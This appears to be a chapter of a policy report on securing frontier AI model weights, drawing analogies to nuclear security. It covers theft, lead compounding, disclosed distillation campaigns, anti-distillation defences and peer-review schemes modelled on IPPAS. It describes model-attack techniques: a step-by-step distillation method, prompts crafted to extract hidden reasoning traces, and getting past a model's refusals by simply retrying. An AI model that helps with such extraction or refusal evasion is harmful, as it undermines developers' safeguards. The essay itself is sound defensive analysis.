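The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) states that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. If one of those models can give such help, it will give a novice the same help in 2045, when its developer may consider it obsolete.

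The world around the model can still change, as suppliers screen orders and software companies repair flaws. AISI describes the lag between closed and open-weight models as preparation time, when defenders can use the best closed models before attackers can download something equally good. Half a year may be enough to repair widely used software, but it is very short for developing and stocking a vaccine.

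Even in software, fixes may not reach users soon enough. Epoch reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 had turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the cost at roughly $1,000 for each of six Firefox releases. The model was six to seven months behind the frontier at the time by Barry's measure, but it could still attack an up-to-date browser.

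The owner of an old model therefore has to consider how much danger a theft would add. Once anyone can download a model with the same dangerous abilities, stealing the old one adds very little. Those abilities are still dangerous, but guarding the old model won't reduce the danger.

This reasoning holds only if someone publishes an equivalent model. If governments ban the publication of models with expert virology skills, as Hendrycks and colleagues propose, or developers leave hazardous data out of training, open-weight models could match an old secret model in every subject except the one that made it dangerous. The old model's owner would then have to guard it for as long as the threat lasted, much as states guard plutonium.

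### Whether a stolen lead can compound

A four-month lead would matter much more if the thief could use it to get further ahead. AI models now do part of the work of AI research, so a developer with a stolen frontier model might build its next model faster, use that one to work faster still, and never lose the lead.

A simple calculation shows when this would happen. Let L be the thief's lead in months, and let g be the extra months of progress that the thief makes for each month of access to a better model than it would otherwise have. The first lead produces an extra g × L months, which produce another g² × L, and so on. If g is less than 1, the extra gains shrink each time and add up to:

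total lead = L ÷ (1 − g)

A four-month lead lasts 4.4 months in total if g is 0.1, and eight months if g is 0.5. If g reaches 1, the gains stop shrinking and the lead never runs out. The right value of g is smaller than the speedup that labs usually discuss, because the thief could already use an open-weight model for research. Anthropic's threshold of doubled progress compares a lab with AI help to one without it, so even a model that crossed the threshold would not put g at 1.

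OpenAI has published the most detailed figures. In the November 2026 edition of *Research acceleration*, it estimates that its agents completed 46 per cent of research tasks lasting two to four hours by themselves in October, up from 23 per cent in March. For tasks lasting four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13 to 35 per cent. The agents succeeded in 79 per cent of assignments to monitor a training run but only 25 per cent of assignments to write code for running and serving models.

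Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports that 27 of 28 OpenAI researchers would rather have the latest internal model than a mid-career engineer plus a 2024 model. But OpenAI warned that part of the rise in success rates may come from changes in which tasks people hand over. The researchers credited every core idea in GPT-6 Astra to people, but some who work on the first stage of training said they had developed ideas for GPT-6.2 Astra, which came out in November, together with OpenAI's coding agent.

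TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* points out that more activity doesn't necessarily mean faster science. The September edition of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) had already called the effect of the company's tools meaningful, but expected overall progress to grow more slowly than their use because research has many other bottlenecks. One of these is computing power, which a thief of model weights has to obtain separately.

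The capability index gives a check on the size of the effect. A Russian news article, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), reports that OpenAI's internal version of the index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, while Epoch's has risen by 14 a year since late 2024. If AI help caused the whole difference, it made progress about 17 per cent faster. With g at 0.17, a four-month lead would grow to 4.8 months. The comparison is crude because the two versions of the index differ, the periods overlap, and labs also bought more chips.

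So a stolen model probably gives a rival developer a useful but temporary boost. But all of this evidence comes from one company's reports about itself, and the trend is upward. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Secure data centres take years to plan, so a lab that waited for proof that g was close to 1 would build them too late.

### When to lower an old model's grade

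An owner can safely relax protection of an old model when a published model matches it in every dangerous ability that set its capability tier. A similar score on a general index is not enough. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, judged that GLM-5.2 probably had the strongest hacking skills of any open-weight model at its release, but found it significantly weaker at hacking than the best closed US models.

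The comparison should assume a determined user who gets past the published model's refusals. DeepSeek V4-Pro sometimes refused AISI's tasks, and AISI got past the refusals just by trying again.

The measured lags can help a lab plan how long to protect its weights, but they can't predict exactly when open-weight models will catch up. Suppose a developer finishes a model three months before release, and the model is seven months ahead of the trend in hacking. If open-weight models are otherwise seven months behind, the developer should plan for about 17 months of full protection and then test whether open-weight models have caught up. A fixed expiry date would often be wrong because the lag varies. The open-weight releases that Raschka lists were between 64 and 175 days behind when they came out.

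After about a year, running the stolen model may also waste hardware. Epoch found in 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched frontier performance within a year. A thief whose year-old model needs 16 data centre accelerators might get the same performance from a free model on a gaming computer.

Weights given a lower grade should still have some protection. Old weights may reveal how the developer designed a newer model, and the newer model may be the old one with further training. The lab should check for both possibilities before it moves the old weights to a less secure system. Members of a common grading scheme could also ask the body that tests new models to confirm any lowered grade, since each lab would save money by declaring its old models harmless.

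Retirement also makes weights easier to guard, because a model that nobody runs can stay on a single encrypted disk in a locked room. If nobody needs the model any more, the lab can delete every copy it controls in an afternoon, at a lower cost than disposing of plutonium.

### Why the newest models need the most protection

A thief who steals a model before its release gains the months until release plus the time others need to catch up afterwards. If the release is three months away and open-weight models need another four months to catch up, the thief has a lead of seven months, or more than eight index points. Raschka and Epoch both note that labs may have unreleased models better than any in the two comparisons, so outsiders can't calculate the size of such a lead.

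Theft before release also takes away the defenders' preparation time. While only the developer has access to a model, software companies cannot use it to find flaws in their own products. The thief could start searching for those flaws first, perhaps months before the companies can, unless the developer had already begun its own search. This is one more reason to put the protection in place before training begins.

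Stolen weights lose their relative value within months, but an intruder who stays in the network can take each new model as it appears. This is realistic, because RAND found that advanced groups remain hidden for years. Finding such an intruder protects every future model, so it is a better use of money than adding barriers around a two-year-old model that the intruder probably no longer wants.

Concentrating security on the newest models also limits its cost. A state that keeps separating plutonium has more to guard every year until it disposes of some, whereas a lab can reuse the same secure machines for successive models, as long as it moves each old model off them when an equivalent is published. If an old model has a dangerous ability that no published model has, the lab has to keep it secured or delete it.

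## Losing capability through a model's outputs

Even if a lab keeps every copy of its newest model secure, a rival can train its own model on the answers the lab sends to customers. A nuclear reactor's customers can't make plutonium from the electricity they buy. The plutonium stays in the used fuel, which the operator can count and lock up. A model's answers, however, come from the same ability that makes its weights worth stealing, and each one shows a little of how the model solves a problem.

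### How distillation works

A developer who wants to copy a skill by distillation takes four steps:

1. It chooses the skill, such as programming, and writes a large number of tasks that require it.
2. It sends the tasks to the stronger model, the teacher, and saves the answers. If it can, it also collects the reasoning traces, the intermediate steps that the teacher writes before it answers.
3. It removes answers that are wrong, repetitive or useless.
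4. It trains its own model, the student, to give the remaining answers to the same tasks.

The last step is ordinary training, which here reduces the student's error on each token of the teacher's answer:

error = −ln(probability the student gave to the teacher's token)

The error is 2.3 if the student gave that token a probability of 10 per cent, and it falls to 0.69 if training raises the probability to 50 per cent. After enough examples, the student also gets better at similar tasks that it has not seen. Its weights still differ from the teacher's, so an investigator who compared the two files would not find a copy.

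*Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, describes two further uses of a teacher model. The teacher can clean the student's training data, and it can grade the student's attempts at hard problems so that training rewards the successful ones. Grading a simple sum is easy, but checking whether the student has correctly translated a whole program into another programming language takes a very capable model. A student that learns from graded attempts is not limited to imitating the teacher's answers.

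Distillation is often legitimate. Labs use it to make smaller and cheaper versions of their own models, and OpenAI offers customers tools for it. The dispute is about companies that distill a model without its owner's permission.

Extracting a model's weights from its answers is much harder than copying its abilities. In 2024, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues recovered the final layer of two small OpenAI models for less than $20, using features that revealed the probability the model assigned to each token. OpenAI and Google then changed their services to prevent the attack. It is now mainly of historical interest, because it recovered only a small part of each model, and copiers can get useful abilities without any of the original weights.

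### The campaigns that labs have disclosed

Anthropic does not sell access to its Claude models in China. In Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), published in February, the company accused three Chinese developers of getting access through resellers and fraudulent accounts. It made larger accusations later in the year. Lawfare describes a letter to US lawmakers about Alibaba, Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) gives newer figures for the same company, and The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Accuses Chinese Models Moonshot & DeepSeek Of Secretly Routing Claude Data* gives newer figures for Moonshot. All the counts are Anthropic's own:

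| Company accused | Period | Exchanges with Claude | Fraudulent accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Before 23 February 2026 | Over 150,000 | Part of about 24,000 |
| Moonshot | Before 23 February 2026 | Over 3.4 million | Part of about 24,000 |
| MiniMax | Before 23 February 2026 | Over 13 million | Part of about 24,000 |
| Alibaba | 22 April to 5 June 2026 | 28.8 million | Over 25,000 |
| Alibaba | May to July 2026 | Over 151 million | Over 3,500 |
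| Moonshot | May to July 2026 | Over 23 million | 5,380 |

The two periods for Alibaba overlap, so the figures can't be added together. The numbers of accounts also differ so much that Anthropic may have counted them differently.

The 151 million exchanges average about 470 per account per day, or one every three minutes around the clock, a pace no single person could keep up. The accounts in the February disclosure averaged fewer than 700 exchanges each in total, which is much easier to mistake for ordinary use. One reseller ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the copiers' requests with those of unrelated customers.

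When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. According to The Free Press Journal, Moonshot secretly passed its own customers' requests to Claude, presented the answers as its own and trained on the results. It relayed nearly 300,000 requests in one ten-day period. Using customers' requests saves a copier the work of inventing tasks. Anthropic also alleged that SenseTime had bought transcripts of Claude's answers from data vendors, so a developer may not need an account to copy a model.

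OpenAI made similar accusations in February 2026, telling a congressional committee that DeepSeek and others were using disguised distillation to "free-ride" on its investments, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic says Chinese AI firms, including DeepSeek, 'distilled' Claude* (2026). Google has reported a single campaign of more than 100,000 prompts aimed at extracting reasoning traces, but did not name the company responsible.

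### The September 2026 warning and the replies

On 8 September 2026 the US National Security Agency, the cyber-defence agency CISA and the FBI published a joint warning, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*. The agencies write that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI have extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's awareness. They call distillation the "core" of the firms' development strategy and say that DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million is misleading because it leaves out the cost of the distilled data.

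China's commerce ministry called the accusations "groundless", according to The Straits Times' *China says US accusations of AI theft are ‘groundless’*. The ministry also said that developers everywhere, including American ones, use distillation, and accused Washington of a double standard, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* in the state-run Global Times. Moonshot declined to comment. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.AI did not immediately respond, according to National Herald's *US-China AI race heats up over alleged model ‘distillation’*.

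The charge of a double standard has some basis. Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns* reports OpenAI's statement that Elon Musk admitted in court to using OpenAI's outputs to train models at his company, xAI. But although distillation is common, that does not answer the accusation that the Chinese firms used thousands of fraudulent accounts to do it.

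Global Times also objects that the agencies gave no evidence. The agencies do list the models they say each firm copied, but at least one of their dates must be wrong. They say DeepSeek distilled GPT-5, among other models, between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, months after R1 came out. DeepSeek may have used it for later versions.

Anthropic's account is easier to assess because it explains how the company identified those responsible. It traced some of DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers, matched details of Moonshot's requests to the public profiles of senior staff, and compared the timing of MiniMax's campaign with that firm's product plans. Other companies saw some of the same activity on their own systems. Anthropic competes with the firms it accuses and supports export controls against China, so it has an interest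 in the outcome. Still, the evidence that large campaigns took place is fairly strong, though it does not establish how much they achieved.

### How much ability a copier gains

Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, estimated that the 16 million exchanges in Anthropic's February disclosure contained 150 to 400 billion tokens. CNAS compares this with the worked solutions that DeepSeek used to train R1, which Epoch AI put at 6.4 billion tokens. A third of Lambert's estimate would be 50 to 133 billion tokens, or 8 to 21 times the R1 figure, though CNAS describes even that fraction as larger "by orders of magnitude".

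Of the three firms, MiniMax accounted for about four fifths of the exchanges and DeepSeek for about 1 per cent. At Lambert's ratio, DeepSeek's share is 1.4 to 3.8 billion tokens, less than R1's set of solutions. If the exchanges that Anthropic later attributed to Alibaba were as long, they would contain 1.4 to 3.8 trillion tokens. The evidence of large-scale copying is therefore much stronger for some firms than for others.

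A student also needs a good base model before it can learn much from a teacher. Developers train such a model on perhaps 20 trillion tokens of text. The computing power needed to train a given model is roughly proportional to the number of tokens, so training it on another 400 billion distilled tokens would add only about 2 per cent. The copier must still pay to train the base model or start from a published one. It also needs engineers who can choose useful tasks, filter the answers and run further training without damaging the student's other skills. The teacher's owner does bear one cost of distillation, because it supplies the chips that generate the answers.

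A model copied through another model's outputs is usually less capable than the original. The Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026) reports that an April 2026 White House memorandum said the copiers could not replicate the full capabilities of American models but could sell similar models for less.

Nobody has measured how much of China's progress comes from distillation. A clean test would require training the same model twice, with and without the distilled data. Outsiders have neither the data nor the hundreds of millions of dollars that CNAS expects this to cost. Comparing finished models doesn't answer the question either. Chinese models do relatively well at programming and science and worse at abstract puzzles, which could be because programming skills are easier to distil or because Chinese firms have used their limited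 computing power on the skills that customers pay for.

CNAS argues that competitive companies would not run such large campaigns unless they worked, and quotes a Fudan University researcher who urged Chinese firms to stop relying on shortcuts. This is good evidence that distillation helps, but it does not show that distillation is the core of the firms' strategy. The US agencies draw that conclusion mainly from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, though a company may send millions of requests simply because they are cheap.

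### Research ideas and the Khan network

Ideas about how to build and train models can also leave a lab without anyone taking the weights. They include the network's design, the choice of training data and tricks for training more efficiently. An engineer can remember many of these ideas, which is why Brundage would stop trying to keep most of them secret. California, where several frontier labs are based, generally does not let employers stop staff from joining a competitor.

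Such ideas can be very valuable. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that better methods had halved the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, a developer who learned two years' worth of a rival's unpublished methods would need only an eighth of the computing power. Epoch's range was 5 to 14 months per halving, so the reduction could be from about 3-fold to 28-fold. Unlike a stolen model, an idea can also improve every model the developer trains afterwards.

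Knowledge has leaked in the nuclear field too. In the 1970s Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked for a Dutch subcontractor of the European enrichment company Urenco. He took centrifuge designs and information about suppliers back to Pakistan and used them in its enrichment programme. His network later sold designs and parts to Iran, Libya and North Korea.

The buyers still had to make or import thousands of precise machines, get them to run together and feed them uranium. Iran obtained its first designs in 1987 but did not announce until April 2006 that it had enriched uranium to the level used in reactor fuel. Libya even bought a weapon design, but it gave up its programme in December 2003 without having made any highly enriched uranium. Two months earlier, Western governments had intercepted a shipment of centrifuge parts bound for Libya, which they could not have done with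 a drawing.

Someone who gets a leaked research idea still needs chips, data and months of training to use it, just as someone who gets a centrifuge design still needs material and equipment. Export controls on chips can therefore limit what a rival does with the idea, as controls on those goods limited Khan's customers. The comparison is weaker for a large AI company that already has a data centre and can try the idea the same week. It does not fit stolen weights, because someone else has already done the training.

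Distillation falls between obtaining a method and obtaining a finished model. The copier receives worked examples and has to do some training to benefit from them. For Khan's customers, something similar would have been buying partly enriched uranium, which they would then have had to enrich further.

### Defences and their cost to honest users

A lab can make distillation more difficult, but every measure also affects people who are not copying anything:

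| Defence | Effect on a copier | Cost to honest users |
|---|---|---|
| Identity checks | Replacement accounts are harder to open | Less privacy; delays; some people lack suitable documents |
| Rate limits | The copier needs more accounts | Companies with heavy legitimate use run into the limit |
| Detection of coordinated accounts | The lab can close a whole group at once | The lab monitors prompts and sometimes closes the wrong accounts |
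| Hidden reasoning | The copier loses valuable training data | Users cannot check how the model reached an answer |
| Altered answers | The collected data are less useful | Wrongly suspected users get worse answers without knowing it |
| Restricted release | Most copiers have no access | Most customers have no access either |

Rate limits do little by themselves. If a lab allowed each account 200 exchanges a day, Alibaba's alleged campaign, which averaged about 1.6 million a day, would have needed some 8,200 accounts, far fewer than the single reseller ran. Identity checks make each account more expensive, so the two measures work better together. Anthropic has tightened its checks on accounts for education, security research and start-ups, which copiers had exploited most often, so students and small companies bear much of the inconvenience.

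Detection depends on patterns across many requests, because a single request for help with data analysis looks harmless. According to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026), the US agencies recommend watching for signs such as round-the-clock use, new subscriptions that reach their maximum usage almost immediately, and groups of accounts that behave alike. But a company running its own coding agents overnight may also show the first two signs, and students doing the same class exercise may show the third.

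Even an accurate detector can flag more honest users than copiers. Suppose a service has 10 million accounts, 10,000 of which belong to copiers. A detector that catches 90 per cent of the copiers and wrongly flags one honest account in a thousand will flag 9,000 copiers and 9,990 honest users. The lab could ask everyone flagged for more proof of identity without doing much harm, but secretly giving them worse answers is harder to justify.

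The agencies nevertheless suggest such changes. For suspected copiers, a lab could limit the depth of reasoning, vary the style of correct answers or switch the account to a weaker model without saying so. For confirmed copiers, it could alter the answers themselves. Labs should alter answers only in confirmed cases, because a suspected copier may be an honest user who relies on them for medical or engineering work. Labs should also let suspected users appeal, which users can't do unless they know that something has changed.

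Many US labs hide their models' reasoning traces, but copiers try to extract them with carefully worded prompts. DeepSeek's prompts allegedly asked Claude to imagine and write out the reasoning behind an answer it had already given. In October, *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals* (Townsend, 2026) reported that a flaw at OpenAI had let researchers move reasoning traces between models, which could make distillation cheaper.

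Restricting release is the most effective defence, but it has the greatest drawbacks because the developer loses income and defenders lose time to prepare. A few careless or dishonest customers may also be enough to defeat it. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers misuse from December 2025 to August 2026. Its only case involving the company's Fable or Mythos-class models was illicit distillation.

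### What labs can share about copiers

A copier can spread its requests over several labs, cloud companies and resellers so that each sees only a small part of the campaign. Sometimes the developer sees none of it. For example, when a customer uses Claude through Amazon's cloud, the request goes to Amazon, which promises not to share customers' inputs and outputs with the models' developers. Honest customers value that promise, but it also prevents Anthropic from checking those inputs for suspicious prompts.

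Companies can still exchange information about attackers without sharing whole conversations. They can share network addresses, the wording of templates that copiers reuse, the times when groups of accounts are active, and coded payment details that reveal only whether two companies have seen the same card. Anthropic already shares technical indicators with other labs, cloud providers and authorities. The US agencies recommend that companies compare such signs across their systems.

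Sharing the prompts themselves would be risky. Anthropic found working passwords for a Russian government database and material from a Chinese police system in requests that Chinese companies allegedly relayed to Claude. The people who typed those requests did not know that an American company would receive them. Privacy law limits what labs may pass on, and competition law may limit agreements between rivals about which customers to refuse. Labs also have to keep detection methods confidential, because OpenAI has seen copiers change tactics in response to new protections.

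Blocking the accounts does not punish anyone, and the accused firms are outside American jurisdiction. In April, the White House promised to act against distillation. In *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, Uren (2026) doubted that the plan would frighten China's labs. The much larger campaigns that Anthropic reported for May to July suggest he was right, at least about the first few months.

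### Why guarding the file is not enough

Unlike a thief who has the weights, a distiller gets only the skills that the model demonstrates in its answers, and the lab can cut off those answers by closing the distiller's accounts. If a model reliably refuses to help with biological weapons, a student model trained on its answers should learn little about them directly. Hacking skills are harder to withhold, because many of them are also useful in ordinary programming. In a letter to lawmakers, Anthropic warned that Alibaba's campaign would help Chinese companies match Mythos Preview's hacking ability sooner.

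Protecting the weights is therefore still worthwhile, but it cannot by itself contain the abilities of a model sold to the public. Under an agreement that covers only the weights file, a member could meet every security requirement while a rival used paid accounts to copy the model's most valuable skills. For most models, governments may decide to accept this loss in exchange for wide use. If they want to contain a particular ability, they also have to agree on who may use the model for it, how the developer checks those users, and what the developer must report when it finds a copying campaign.

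## Reviewing one another's security and sharing good practice

People who check a protection system they designed tend to overlook the weaknesses they missed when designing it. Governments with nuclear facilities partly address this by inviting experts from other countries to review their security. They also share advice through a forum for operators and report thefts to a common database. AI labs could adopt these arrangements with fewer changes than most nuclear practices need, although labs compete with one another much more than nuclear operators do.

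### An IAEA mission from invitation to follow-up

The IAEA has offered its International Physical Protection Advisory Service (IPPAS) since 1995. Under the IAEA's *International Physical Protection Advisory Service (IPPAS) Guidelines* (2014), a mission begins only after a government formally requests one. The government and the agency then agree on the scope. The host can choose a review of one or more of its national rules, a nuclear facility, transport, radioactive sources and computer security.

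The IAEA proposes a team leader and experts from its member states, and the host can refuse any of them. Three or four months before the visit, the leader and an IAEA official meet the host to settle which sites the team will see and whom it will interview. The host sends its laws, regulations and general descriptions of the sites at least a month before the visit.

The visit usually takes two weeks. The experts read documents, interview officials and operators, and watch how staff apply the rules at one or more sites. In *IPPAS Missions*, Bayer draws on his experience as a reviewer, a team leader and the Australian government's coordinator for missions to Australia. He advises reviewers to accept the host's information at face value, because they are there as advisers, not inspectors.

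The host decides how much sensitive information to provide. A review team may not learn what the design basis threat contains, how long the barriers would delay an intruder or how quickly the guards would arrive. Without these facts it can't judge whether a site would stop an attack, so it reviews how the host tests this. The team could therefore approve an operator's exercise programme without learning whether the guards usually stop the mock attackers.

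Before leaving, the team gives the host a draft report. Its recommendations are based on the convention and the IAEA's main guidance, and its suggestions on practice elsewhere. It also lists good practices that other countries might copy. The host has four weeks to comment. The host and the IAEA each receive one of the two copies of the final report. The IAEA treats the report as highly confidential and shows it to no third party without the host's permission. The team destroys or returns its sensitive notes.

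None of the advice is binding. The agency recommends a follow-up mission after three to five years to see what the host has done, but the host has to request that one too.

### The mission to Pakistan

The 112th mission ended in Pakistan on 9 October 2026, according to Rediff's *IAEA clean chit for Pakistan's nuclear weapons* (2026). A former head of Morocco's nuclear regulator led a team of seven, with experts from China, Romania, Russia and Slovakia and two IAEA staff. They reviewed the national rules and visited one site, a nuclear power plant in Karachi that ran from 1971 to 2021. Staff there are dismantling the plant and still store used fuel.

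The IAEA announced that Pakistan had a "robust nuclear security regime", which the operator applied appropriately at the facility the team visited. The mission covered civilian rules and a single closed reactor, so its findings do not apply to nuclear weapons, despite Rediff's headline.

The team's membership is more informative than the praise. Pakistan let Chinese and Russian experts study how it protects a nuclear site, and Associated Press of Pakistan's *Pakistan reaffirms commitment to nuclear safety, security at IAEA Board of Governors* reports that Pakistani experts joined a mission to China the same year. France, Britain and the United States have also hosted missions. Governments evidently believe they can show outsiders a lot without helping a thief, at least when they choose the outsiders and the sites.

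### Whether the missions change anything

The IAEA's *Strengthening Global Nuclear Security Through IPPAS Missions* (2025) credits the missions with "tangible improvements" worldwide. This is weak evidence because the IAEA runs the service itself. The mission reports are confidential, so outsiders can't use them to check the claim.

Bayer describes the experience of Australia, which hosted a mission in 2013 and a follow-up in 2017. By the follow-up, Australia had dealt with some of the recommendations, was still working on others, and had rejected a few. Some had turned into new recommendations. Bayer found the same mixture in other countries. He also thinks preparing for a mission is valuable in itself, since doing so led Australia to compile its first full description of its nuclear security.

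Follow-up missions are the best opportunity to find out whether advice led to action, but many hosts skip them. Of the first 96 reviews the IAEA completed, in 57 countries, only 22 were follow-ups, so at most 22 of the 57 hosts had asked for one. Hosts may also use a follow-up to have more subjects reviewed. Switzerland first hosted a mission in 2018 and had all five subjects reviewed by the end of its follow-up, according to Nuclear Engineering International.

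*International Nuclear Security Peer Reviews* (Nilsson, Bernhard and Jorant, 2016) criticises the secrecy of review missions. The press release after a mission usually gives the dates and the leader's name but no findings, so neighbouring countries and the public learn little about the host's security. However, the Netherlands, Hungary and Canada published the results on their national rules, and Australia published its report after removing sensitive details. The paper also found that nobody certified the reviewers and that there were far too few for regular missions everywhere.

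Hosts act on some of the advice, according to an official who has seen several missions as both reviewer and host, but nobody has shown how much harder this has made it to steal anything.

### A forum for operators

Government missions visit an operator once every few years at most. Between visits, the people who run security at nuclear sites can compare methods through the World Institute for Nuclear Security (WINS), which opened in Vienna in 2008. WINS holds workshops, trains security managers and publishes guides to good practice, but it has no power to inspect anyone.

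A guide by the International Irradiation Association and World Institute for Nuclear Security (2025) shows how such a forum works. It explains why a thief might want the intensely radioactive cobalt-60 used in machines called irradiators, and what a theft could lead to. WINS wrote it with the trade association of the firms that use these machines, and asks readers to send in improvements. Operators may take such advice more readily than a regulator's instruction, because they helped write it and face no penalty for not following it.

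### The summits and the pace of reviews

Heads of government took up the subject at four Nuclear Security Summits, held in Washington in 2010, Seoul in 2012, The Hague in 2014 and Washington in 2016. Leaders were expected to arrive with a promise and report at the next summit on whether they had kept it. Ukraine, for example, promised in 2010 to give up all its highly enriched uranium and had sent the last of it to Russia by the Seoul summit. In 2014, 35 countries signed an initiative whose commitments included wider use of IPPAS. According to Bayer, the early IPPAS missions had gone mostly to countries with small or new nuclear security systems, and the summits encouraged all countries to take part.

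The number of missions suggests that this attention helped while it lasted. There had been 63 missions by late 2014, according to the IAEA's guidelines, and 74 by October 2016, according to Nilsson and colleagues, a rate of five or six a year. In the ten years since then there have been 38, or 3.8 a year. That is close to the average of 3.6 in the first two decades and far below the 20 or so a year that Nilsson and colleagues recommended. The pandemic explains part of the slowdown, but a voluntary system also seems to need someone senior who keeps asking whether people are using it.

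### The incident database

Reviewers look for weaknesses before a theft, while the IAEA's incident database records what has already gone wrong, from stolen material to contaminated scrap metal. The American Nuclear Society's *More than half of material thefts reported to IAEA occurred during transport* (2026) reports that 145 states voluntarily contribute to the database, which held 4,626 incidents for 1993 to 2025, including 730 thefts or attempted thefts. Most of the thefts happened during transport, which no single country could have established so clearly from its own few cases.

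The database is a less reliable measure of how often thefts happen. Reported incidents rose from 147 in 2024 to 236 in 2025, but the IAEA attributes the increase to late reports of older events. Only 34 of the 145 states reported anything in 2025. The other 111 may have had no incidents, not noticed them, or not reported them.

An incident database for AI labs would have the same gap, and probably a larger one, since a thief can copy weights without removing anything. It would be more useful for learning how thieves get in than for counting thefts.

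### What these arrangements depend on

Missions, forums and incident reports need the host's consent and some assurance that what it reveals will stay confidential. The participants also need a common enemy. Pakistan and the governments that sent reviewers, for example, all want to keep nuclear material from terrorists. These conditions are the same for fissile material and model weights.

Competition gives AI labs less reason than nuclear operators to help one another with security. A power station in Slovakia seldom competes for customers with one in Pakistan, so its engineers lose nothing by explaining how they organise their guards. AI labs sell similar products to the same customers, and a few months' lead can be very valuable. A lab might be glad if a rival had to spend heavily on security or suffered an embarrassing break-in.

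Labs still have some reasons to help one another. A model stolen from one lab can be used against everyone, including the other labs. A serious theft could also bring strict rules for the whole industry, much as the accident at Fukushima led Germany to close reactors that had nothing wrong with them. Since labs buy chips and cloud services from the same few suppliers, a flaw that one lab finds often exists in the others' systems too.

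### What labs have so far

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, is the closest AI equivalent to WINS. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in 2023, and others joined later. Its members agreed in 2025 to share information about flaws, threats and dangerous capabilities in frontier models. The Forum has also published advice on basic security practices, including how to protect weights. Weight security is only one of several subjects it covers, and it doesn't send engineers to inspect members' systems.

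The SL5 Task Force works directly on weight security and wrote the draft standard for guarding weights in use. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, it has about 50 participants from labs, chipmakers, data centre operators and the national security field. Executives discuss obstacles in one group, while engineers in another work on security for machines, networks, software, suppliers and staff. They plan to produce a standard, a roadmap and working prototypes. The task force is therefore more like the experts who wrote the IAEA's recommendations than the review teams that visit countries. Its mission covers only American labs.

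Among newer arrangements, the White House accord of September 2026 includes an outside auditor, Illinois has an audit law, and California has a register of auditors. An audit law can oblige a company to accept a review, which IPPAS cannot do to a state. A register may help with the problem Nilsson and colleagues found, that nobody vouches for the reviewers' skills. But an AI audit may check whether a company ran the safety tests it promised, or confirm that it has a security policy, without examining whether anyone could copy the weights. Any of these three arrangements should count as a review of weight security only if its terms name the attackers that the machines holding the weights should resist, require the auditor to examine those machines, and allow a test attack.

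The terms of an incident-reporting rule determine which thefts of weights it covers. California's 2025 law on frontier AI makes large developers publish how they protect unreleased weights. It also makes them report thefts of weights, but only those that lead to death or injury, so they would not have to report a quiet theft by a spy agency. The EU's Code of Practice is broader. It treats the theft of weights as a serious incident even if no one is hurt, and expects signatories to report it, normally within five days.

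### A review of one lab

Suppose that eight labs set up a small neutral body to review their weight security, with its own staff and some engineers on loan from the labs. It could keep much of the IPPAS procedure:

| | IPPAS mission | Review of a lab |
|---|---|---|
| Who asks | The state, when it wishes | The lab, which commits itself in advance to a review every year |
| Scope | The host and the IAEA agree on it | Every site that holds weights above an agreed tier; reviewers choose which to visit |
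| Access | The host decides | Designs, logs and staff, but not the weights, training code or customers' data |
| Reviewers | The host can refuse anyone | The host can refuse individuals, but not everyone from the pool |
| Findings | Two confidential copies | Full report stays with the lab; the body keeps a checksum and a short summary |
| Test attack | No; the team may watch exercises | Yes, with a harmless file |
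| Return visit | After three to five years, on request | After six months, automatically |

Security reviews of AI labs have to be faster than the IAEA's reviews, which take nine to twelve months from request to final report. In that time, a lab may replace its best model and move into new data centres, and open-weight models may catch up with the model the review was meant to protect.

The work needs few staff because there are so few frontier labs. If six reviewers each spend three weeks a year on each of eight labs, the reviews take 144 working weeks. If the return visits take half as long, the total is 216 weeks, or fewer than five people working full time. Bayer mentions a permanent IPPAS team as an option if many states asked for regular missions, but warns that it would lose the variety of experience that national experts bring. The engineers on loan would supply some of that variety.

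The reviewers would start with the lab's statement of which attackers it can stop. If a lab claims SL3, they would check its protections against crime syndicates and insiders, and would not mark it down for failing to stop a foreign intelligence service. They would compare the register of authorised copies with what they find on a sample of machines, ask who can lift the egress limit, and talk to the administrators without their managers present.

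### The test attack

Sandia National Laboratories' *INFCIRC/225/Revision 5* (2011) lists mock attacks on nuclear sites, or "force-on-force" exercises, under performance testing. The state and its operators, rather than IPPAS, are responsible for that testing. A review of an AI lab should include such a test, because documents and interviews show only how the lab's staff believe its protections work.

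The reviewers could run the harmless-file test described earlier for egress limits twice, starting once with an employee's password and once with an administrator's rights. The monitoring software would treat the file as a model. Two senior people at the lab would know the date so they could stop the test if it disrupted the service, but the staff who watch for intruders would not be told.

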